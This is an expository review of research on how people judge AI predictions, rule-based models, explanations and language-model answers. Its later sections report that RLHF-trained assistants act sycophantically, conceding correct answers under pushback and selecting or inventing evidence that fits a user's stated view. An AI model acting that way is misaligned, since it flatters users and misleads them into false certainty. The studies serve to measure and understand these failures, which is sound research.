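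These language models are all out of date now, and there is less evidence on how well people's expectations fit current ones. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026) compares students with six chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. It applies a method that exam boards use to detect unfair questions, flagging those that one group finds unusually hard or easy given its overall performance. Subject experts then examined the flagged questions for features that helped or hindered the chatbots. This can reveal where a question's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for chatbots, but measuring the error in users' expectations would require asking users for new predictions.

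### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

People also judge a record differently depending on what they think produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analysed 810 people's answers, after excluding the fastest and slowest participants. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided whether to count on the ninth outcome to be a success. The researchers attributed the same sequences to an AI predicting share prices, a person predicting share prices, or dice rolls that had to beat a fixed but unknown number.

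Participants counted on success more often after a mostly successful sequence than after the same sequence with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human". The contrast between AI and dice is clear, but the evidence that people treat AI differently from a human forecaster is weaker, because that difference was statistically significant in the researchers' regression but not in a simple comparison of the two groups (p = 0.19).

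The order of the outcomes mattered mainly for dice. When the successes came late in the sequence, participants were 14 points less likely to expect another success than when they came early. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. A long run doesn't look random, so people who judge by resemblance expect it to end.

Participants drew the weakest conclusions from the dice rolls, which arguably justified the strongest. Six successes in eight rolls are good evidence that the number to beat is low. Share prices over five days reveal very little about the price on the sixth, so six correct predictions out of eight are mostly luck, whether a person or an AI made them. However, the experiment recorded only yes-or-no choices, so its results can't show how confident participants were.

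### Carrying trust from one task to another

A language model may be good at one task and poor at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. In 7,200 trials, 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten trials per task, and saw the correct answer after each trial.

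Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. When the researchers left the earlier rating out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting rating. That accuracy depended on the random order, so the link was not just due to some people being more optimistic than others.

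Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That standard seems too strict, because their participants did not know that the three accuracies were unrelated, and a system that is good at one task may well be better at others. Vafa and colleagues' participants usually did not generalise at all, but they had seen only one answer, while Biswas and colleagues' participants had seen ten.

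Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the correct change from how firmly each person held their starting belief. For example, someone might think the assistant is 70% accurate and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to 56%, but if they changed it only half as far as they should, it would fall to 63%.

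This slow adjustment makes a mistaken starting belief last longer. A person who finishes the picture questions believing that the assistant is 90% accurate will begin the grammar task about 9 points more confident in it than someone who finished at 60%, even though the assistant gets most of the grammar questions wrong. Participants were also more likely to let the assistant answer for them when they believed it was accurate, so the extra confidence can lead directly to wrong answers.

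## Reading a model's rules and explanations

Some models show users how they reach a prediction. The easiest to read consist of if-then rules, such as "if a mushroom has a white veil and a foul smell, then it is poisonous". A user can check such a rule against what they already know before seeing whether its predictions come true. This can expose a bad rule, but it also lets the user's existing beliefs and mental pictures influence how they judge the rule.

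### Confidence and support

Software that learns rules from data usually reports two numbers with each rule. Confidence is how often the rule's prediction is right among the cases that meet its conditions. Support is the number of cases that meet the conditions and have the predicted outcome, given as a count or as a share of all the data. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers rented their homes and had irregular incomes, and 40 of those 50 defaulted. The rule "if an applicant rents and has an irregular income, they will default" has a confidence of 40/50, or 80%, and a support of 40 cases, or 4%.

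Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that could distort how people read such rules. An analyst who relies on the representativeness heuristic may prefer a rule whose conditions match their mental image of a defaulter, even if another rule separates defaulters from repayers better. They may also prefer more specific conditions. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel and Neter, participants read a letter describing snowy mountains and clean streets. About 75% thought the writer was more likely to be in Switzerland than in Europe. This can't be true, because Switzerland is in Europe. A rule about a narrow group could seem more convincing than a rule about a wider one for the same reason, even though fewer cases support it.

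Confirmation bias could affect which rules an analyst picks. Rule-learning software sometimes produces rules that contradict each other, so an analyst who already distrusts renters can pick the rules that count against them and ignore the rest.

People may also pay too little attention to how much data a rule is based on. Suppose one rule is right in 9 of 10 cases and another in 80 of 100. The first looks better, but if every level of accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, there is only a 68% chance that it is more accurate. The 95% interval, a range of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well, is roughly 60% to 98% for the first rule and 71% to 87% for the second, and both intervals have a midpoint of about 79%.

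The first rule looks even weaker if the software found it by searching through many candidates. Suppose 1,000 rules each cover ten cases and have a true accuracy of 70%. About 149 of them would be right in at least nine of the ten cases by luck. If each rule covered 100 cases, probably none would reach 90%.

Kliegr and colleagues also treat support as a kind of base rate, but the two numbers are different. In the earlier loan example, 92% of applicants repay, so a rule that predicts repayment with 92% confidence is no better than guessing that every applicant will repay, however many cases the rule covers. To see this, a user needs to know how common the predicted outcome is, as well as the rule's confidence and support.

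Kliegr and colleagues took the predictions in their review from psychology and did not test them on machine-learning models. They acknowledge this and call for experiments. They also warn that applied research gives only limited support to the remedies they suggest.

### Experiments on rule length and plausibility

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested some of these ideas using 2,958 judgements from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. In the main experiments, participants saw two learned rules at a time, usually a shorter and a longer one, and said which was more plausible. The researchers chose topics on which people could understand the rules but not easily check them.

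Two rules of very different lengths can be about equally good. From data on 8,124 mushrooms, one method learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and all 2,160 foul-smelling mushrooms were poisonous. Another method learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. All 2,192 mushrooms that fitted this description were poisonous.

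Computer scientists have often assumed that people find shorter rules easier to accept. Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign of this on any of their four topics, and on two of them people preferred longer rules. The table gives the correlation between length and plausibility, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Topic of the rules | Correlation between length and plausibility | Correlation with test questions about "and" |
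|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 (could be chance) | – |
| Film ratings | −0.01 (could be chance) | – |

This resembles the Linda problem, but preferring the longer rule is not necessarily a mistake. Adding detail to a claim can't make it more probable, but adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its prediction more accurate, because the rule then applies to a narrower set of cases. The participants did not know how accurate the rules were, so they had some reason to expect the longer one to be more accurate.

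Some people may also have misunderstood the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment on the Linda problem in which about a quarter of participants understood "and" in this wider sense. People who read a rule this way would think each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer.

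Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave a second group some test questions in which one rule combined conditions that could not both be true. In this group, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. However, the questions also changed who took part. In the second group, 31% of people failed the entry quiz for the cities task and 44% failed the one for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% in the first group. Those who remained may have been more careful readers, so the change can't be attributed to the meaning of "and" alone.

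The researchers then displayed each film rule's confidence and support. Participants now found rules with higher confidence more plausible (a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.00 without the figures). Showing support made no detectable difference, with correlations of −0.07 before and −0.08 after.

In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films are bad and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The second predicted that English-language films released in 2010 are bad and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The one-point difference is too small to show that the second rule is more accurate, because its 95% interval runs from 40% to 65%.

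In their review, Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving confidence and support as counts, but this result casts some doubt on that remedy because the participants already had both counts and percentages. The review also suggests showing an interval around the confidence figure, which this experiment did not test. The researchers also did not work out how much support should have mattered in each pair. When two rules are both little better than chance, more data behind one does not make it much more useful.

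The experiments provide some indirect evidence that people judge rules by resemblance. Other participants rated how relevant single conditions were to the outcome. Rules about cities seemed more plausible when their conditions were rated more relevant. For rules about mushrooms, plausibility rose with the rating of the most relevant condition (a correlation of 0.27) but not with the average rating (−0.11), so one condition that fits people's expectations may be enough to make a rule convincing. The researchers found no link between relevance and plausibility for rules about traffic accidents. They also did not compare the relevance ratings with how well each condition predicted the outcome, so people may simply have recognised good evidence.

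People also like the conditions of a rule to belong together. In earlier work by Paulheim, people more readily accepted a rule predicting a high quality of living in European capitals of culture with many book publishers than one predicting it in capitals of culture where many airlines were founded. Yet rules with very different conditions can make the same predictions. In data on unemployment in France, rules based on latitude and longitude separated the mainland from the overseas departments, and so did rules based on population and area.

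Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen showed in 2014 that software can favour rules whose conditions belong together without losing much accuracy. Such rules may be easier to accept, but if they make the same predictions as the rules they replace, users have no more reason to believe them.

### How explanations change beliefs

Many models are too complicated to write out as a few rules, so developers often add an explanation of each prediction. The most common kind shows how much each feature of the case contributed to the prediction. For example, if a model estimates the price of a flat, the explanation might show that having a balcony raised the estimate by €500.

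LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for calculating these contributions. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested how such explanations change what people believe. In their first experiment, 607 members of the public decided whether to invest money with strangers. Participants doubled their money if the stranger repaid it and lost it otherwise. They saw ten traits of each stranger, such as patience, agreeableness and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and twenty with a model's prediction, and some participants also saw a LIME explanation of the prediction. They then judged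 the first ten strangers again without help, and never learned during the experiment who had repaid.

At first, participants gave the most weight to agreeableness. The explanations showed that this trait hardly affected the model's predictions, while patience counted in a stranger's favour and competitiveness counted against them. Participants who saw the explanations cut the weight they gave to agreeableness by 45%, but returned to roughly their original weight once the explanations were gone. They also gave more weight to patience and competitiveness, which strengthened beliefs they already held, and these increases lasted.

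The explanations also made participants' decisions worse.

| What participants saw in the second stage | Best decisions before help | Best decisions with help | Best decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the harm from explanations came from giving participants a reason to reject correct predictions about the most competitive strangers. When the model predicted that one of these strangers would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. They made the right decision 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the prediction-only group. In each group, the rates of refusals and right decisions add up to about 100%, so nearly every refusal must have been a mistake.

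Bauer and colleagues call the lasting changes "reminiscent" of confirmation bias, and this caution is justified. The explanations contradicted only one strong belief, by showing that a trait did not matter. People may find it easier to remember that a trait is important than that it is not, whatever they believed beforehand.

### Estate agents and the price of a balcony

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 property professionals in Germany how much they believed three features added to or took off a flat's price per square metre: its city, a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. The professionals then priced eight flats with no help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and a SHAP explanation. Afterwards, they stated their beliefs again. Those who had seen explanations changed their beliefs by €299 on average, compared with about €165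 in each of the other groups.

The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both gave the feature the same direction of effect. Each extra €100 in the explanation's figure raised the final belief by about €47 when the explanation confirmed the person's belief and €30 when it contradicted it. The gap was wider among beliefs that people had held confidently (€45 and €15). Among less confident beliefs, it was small enough to be due to chance. A wider gap for confident beliefs fits what psychologists expect of confirmation bias, but the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

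Bauer and colleagues argue that a person following Bayes' rule would give confirming and contradicting explanations the same weight. That holds only if the two kinds are otherwise alike, and the contradicting explanations were probably further from people's first estimates. Explanations for districts with many Green voters added about €650 on average. A professional who had first said €200 would be €450 away from that figure and count as confirmed, while one who had said −€200 would be €850 away and count as contradicted. Schultze and colleagues found that people give distant advice less weight anyway. The result is therefore good evidence that people learn unevenly from explanations, but not that confirmation bias is the cause.

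Professionals who had seen the model's explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne also applied their new beliefs to a market that the model had not covered. At the end, the professionals priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany. For a district there with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. Neither group was more accurate overall.

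Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) also linked explanations to confirmation bias in a field experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*. They argue that people read a list of contributions as a list of causes, and so apply their own beliefs about what causes what. But the contributions show only how the model reached its prediction. For example, a balcony might raise the estimated price of a flat because flats with balconies tend to be newer, in which case adding one to an old flat would not raise its price by as much.

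### Clinicians and Covid-19 patients

Wysocki and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied health professionals who used a model to help decide about Covid-19 patients. The professionals generally liked having explanations and saw them as a safeguard, but the explanations had negative effects on a significant group of them. The researchers link these effects to confirmation bias.

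*A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (2024) reports that Wysocki and colleagues interviewed 23 professionals, who thought the models most useful for inexperienced staff and for unclear cases, which leave the most room for interpretation. These interviews are closer to real medical work than an investment game is, but the evidence they provide is less precise.

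*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists some of the study's questions, including whether the tool helped when the professional was less confident and whether it helped them make safe decisions. The answers measure how useful people feel a tool is. In Bauer and colleagues' first experiment, people made worse decisions with explanations than without, and a survey of their opinions alone might not have shown this.

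### Highlighted images

For images, an explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the prediction. It doesn't show how the model used those areas. If a model predicts cancer and its heatmap covers a suspicious lump, a doctor may conclude that the model reasoned well. But a model that wrongly classified the same lump as harmless might produce an equally convincing heatmap.

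People may trust a model too much because they take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes this as a quick association that people make without much thought. The survey also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to trust a model that came with an accuracy figure, even when the figure was poor. In another experiment, both AI experts and novices put too much faith in numbers.

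*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist rated both breasts in 15 sets of mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a list of features that had contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps to be plausible, marking the areas most likely to look diseased.

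The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanations they had. The heatmaps and feature lists did little to prevent their errors. This matches the null result for explanations among Dutch police officers. The findings are weaker evidence that plausible heatmaps create false trust, because radiologists without a heatmap also followed wrong suggestions. Radiologists also had to click a button to see the heatmaps, which may have limited any effect, helpful or harmful.

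A heatmap can also mislead users by looking wrong when the model's prediction is correct. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, point out that heatmaps become distorted when an image is blurred or has unusual colours, even after the model has been retrained on such images. They developed a training method to restore the heatmap. Without this method, a user who judges a model by how sensible its heatmap looks could reject a correct prediction because the photograph was blurred.

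More generally, an explanation can be plausible or faithful to how the model works without being both. For instance, if an explanation highlights gendered words in an applicant's biography, this is evidence that the model is biased only if the model used those words.

### Showing evidence for and against

Most explanations support the model's own conclusion. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes a system that gives no recommendation. The user would choose which hypotheses to consider, and the system would show the evidence for and against each one.

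In an early example, Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from one learning method as too short. They preferred a display that gave a weight to every feature of the case and separated the features that supported the diagnosis from those that counted against it. This showed what the experts liked, but not whether the display improved their diagnoses.

Psychology gives some reason to expect a balanced display to help. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wolfe and Britt told people to look for evidence on both sides of a question, and the share who showed a bias towards their own side fell from 50% to 27.5%. But Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants also read evidence on both sides, and still found more fault with the study they disliked. Users who see a balanced display may therefore still judge the opposing evidence unfairly.

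Likelihood ratios are a natural way to build such a display. Suppose that an applicant's irregular income is four times as common among defaulters as among repayers, and that long service with one employer is three times as common among repayers. If the two facts are independent, they multiply the odds of default by 4/3. An officer who looks only at these two figures might put the risk at 57%. But if 8% of applicants default, the odds start at 8/92 and the correct risk is about 10%. A display of evidence for and against therefore also needs to show the base rate, or it may reduce confirmation bias without reducing reliance on representativeness.

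*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a display based on likelihood ratios. People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied less on the model when it was wrong, but they went against it when it was right slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation.

### Explaining the difference

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model produced one answer rather than another. One type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the case that would have led to a different prediction. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model would not have flagged an applicant who had been in the same job two years longer.

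According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, counterfactual explanations can make people examine a model's outputs more closely and rely less on wrong ones, but they require more mental effort. Experts and laypeople alike rated lists of important features as more useful, less frustrating and more trustworthy. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings might therefore pick the kind that is less helpful for noticing errors.

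Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a system that predicted which answer a person would probably choose and explained why the model's answer differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to decide on their own later, compared with explanations that only justified the model's choice. Participants' decisions while using the system were no less accurate.

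A lasting improvement is encouraging, because participants in Bauer and colleagues' first experiment went back to their old view of agreeableness once the explanations stopped. But this kind of explanation depends on a difference between the person's likely answer and the model's. In false confirmation, both give the same wrong answer, so there is no difference to explain. A display of evidence for and against an answer could still help, because it would show the evidence against the one they share.

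## Checking and rating the answers of language models

A language model usually gives its conclusion and the argument for it together. Suppose a loan officer asks one whether a guarantee signed by a borrower's brother is legally binding, and gets three paragraphs explaining why it is. An officer with no legal training has no prior opinion to compare with the answer, so the answer becomes their belief. Any confirmation bias will then appear in how the officer looks for and interprets further evidence. The weight of advice is little help in measuring this bias, because it is calculated from a first estimate, which the officer never really had.

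### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

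Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But after about 16 hours of work each, they favoured the correct answer only about 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

Participants' comments help to explain this. Many treated finding no contradiction as support for the model's answer. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not follow the legal sources and leaned towards the model's answer because they thought AI was usually right.

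### How much of the rise was bias

Some of this is sound reasoning. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who knew only its record should be 75% confident in each answer. Suppose that person then does research that reveals 6 of the 12 wrong answers and casts no doubt on the right ones. Of the remaining 42 answers, 36 are right, so confidence in each of them, including the six undetected wrong answers, should rise to 86%.

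But confidence in the other six wrong answers should fall to zero, so the average across all 12 should drop from 75% to 43%. If the research exposes nothing, the average should stay at 75%. It should not rise, however good or bad the research is, as long as people judge correctly how much their research can reveal. Trusting a mostly correct source can therefore justify the confidence that participants gained when they first read an answer, but not a further average rise in confidence in wrong answers. The participant who fell back on the model's record after a failed search was probably counting that record twice.

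There are two reasons to be cautious about calling the rise confirmation bias, as Recchia and colleagues do. First, twelve wrong answers are a small sample, and the sources that misled the model may have misled participants too. Second, no group researched the questions without first seeing the model's answer, so we can't tell whether the answer made participants' searches one-sided. People who overestimate how much a layperson can learn about surgery in 20 minutes would also become too confident, whichever answer they had read.

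Half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not help. Those who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from another experiment, in which guidance on how to prompt an AI also made no significant difference to confirmation bias.

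Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises scores without anyone catching an error, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

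### Checking figures against a table

Checking is easier when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared next to a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong.

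Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged a figure as wrong. They missed more errors than the other half but also flagged fewer correct figures, so they were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), although this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. Extra work can therefore make people agree with a model more often, whatever they believe about the case. A bank that requires its officers to justify overriding a model but not accepting its answer could see the same effect and mistake it for trust in the model.

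A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate, although they wrongly flagged more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But the sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly flags 20%. With four errors in seven figures, the sceptic is right 76% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. With one error in twenty, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 79%.

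The experimenters also made the first three figures either all correct or all incorrect, but neither this nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had a meaningful effect on how participants treated the rest. The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors in copying digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Readers of legal or medical answers mostly face this last kind of problem, and they have no table to check against.

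### How ratings teach a model to agree

People's judgements of answers also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. If raters favour answers that match their own views, training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users rather than answer accurately.

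Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which are now out of date. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, one of the five, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

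Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, to find out whether raters had encouraged language models to agree with users. A language model labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

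As with other advice, a rater who can't check an answer may reasonably favour one that agrees with a well-founded view. The trouble comes when training turns many such choices into a general rule. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this step mathematically. In the simplest case, where all answers that agree with a user's false claim get one score and all answers that correct it get another, their result becomes

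$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\,(\text{score for agreeing} \,-\, \text{score for correcting})}$$

where β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the usual scoring model, the difference in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 1, the model will agree 34% of the time after training. With β = 5 it will agree 54% of the time, and with β = 10, 76%.

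Training can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, whether the raters favour agreement or correction. If they preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, training with β = 10 would reduce agreement to about 5%. Sycophancy grows when agreement scores higher than correction for the question at hand, and Shapira and colleagues found that it often did in their experiments.

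Measurements at different stages of training broadly support this account. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings, so raters' preferences may not be the only cause.

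Training of this kind also makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose the model agrees with 95% of users' true claims, and training raises the share of false claims it agrees with from 30% to 76%. Before training, the model's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and should raise a user's confidence in a claim from 50% to 76%. Afterwards, the ratio is only 1.25 and confidence should rise only to 56%, so a user who doesn't know about the change will be far too confident.

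### What agreement does to users' beliefs

An agreeable model can mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already think, even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that such examples would mislead even a perfect reasoner who did not know how the model chose them.

One experiment used a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers going up by two", and suggests the second to a chatbot. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. Of the 1,000 possible triples of even numbers from 2 to 20, 8 fit the narrower rule and all fit the wider one. If the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the real rule, this example is 125 times as likely under the narrower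 rule, and the user should become 99% sure of that rule. But if the chatbot picks the example to match the user's suggestion, it is equally likely under either rule, and the user should stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds of this game with GPT-5.1. In each round, participants saw three numbers, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right.

| How the AI chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
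|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In the group shown random examples, 16% dropped out before their final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group shown examples that fitted their guesses, but this difference is too small to explain the gap in discovery. Random examples also led to more discoveries than examples chosen to contradict people, so a chatbot that always disagreed would not be the best replacement. The puzzle is abstract, though, and participants had no attachment to their guesses.

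Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their simulated user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, reasons perfectly and assumes the chatbot is impartial. In each of 100 rounds, the user states a view and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Honest evidence points to the truth 60% of the time, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 12 more reports on one side than the other make the user 99% certain. In some rounds, the chatbot instead selects or invents the evidence that best supports the view the user has just stated.

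When the chatbot gave sycophantic replies in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% certain of the false answer. Even when it did so in only a tenth of rounds, more users became that certain than with an impartial chatbot. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence only partly reduced the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to report. Making users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. Unlike the people in Rabin and Schrag's model, these users interpreted all the evidence correctly, but the chatbot selected what they saw. The simulations show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people.

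Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Batista and Griffiths describe two experiments from 2025. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed personal conflicts with such an AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic models favourably, so training on those ratings would encourage more agreement.

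Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same pattern in people's ratings but little effect on their opinions. They varied only the instructions given to GPT-5.4-mini, creating four versions, and tested how often each was still right after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, including one about a four-day working week, with one version.

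| Instructions to the model | Right after repeated challenges | Discussions that strengthened the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| None | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Agree and validate | 9% | 26% | 10% |

Participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. They changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, with little difference between the versions. The accurate version lowered people's confidence more often than the uninstructed one, but the most sycophantic version lowered it almost as often as the accurate one, which does not fit well with the idea that more agreement simply makes people more certain. The discussions were short, averaging fewer than four exchanges.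 In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ reliably between versions.

The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the tone or the less frequent agreement. If it was the tone, a model could perhaps correct users without losing their approval. The two most agreeable versions were no more popular than the uninstructed one, so users may reward agreement only up to a point.

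### Two models arguing before one judge

A single answer presents one side of a question. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right, hoping that each system would expose the other's errors. This method can also show people evidence against a belief, even if they would not have looked for it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks work, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Participants could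 ask questions in both kinds of session.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, whereas the single adviser left it almost unchanged (61% before and 60% after). Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with the single adviser. Among sceptics it was 5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the sceptics' general views had put them at little disadvantage on these claims, since before the debates they were right 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the mainstream group.

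Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often led judges to resist the single adviser, but in their own figures the judges seem, if anything, too easily persuaded.

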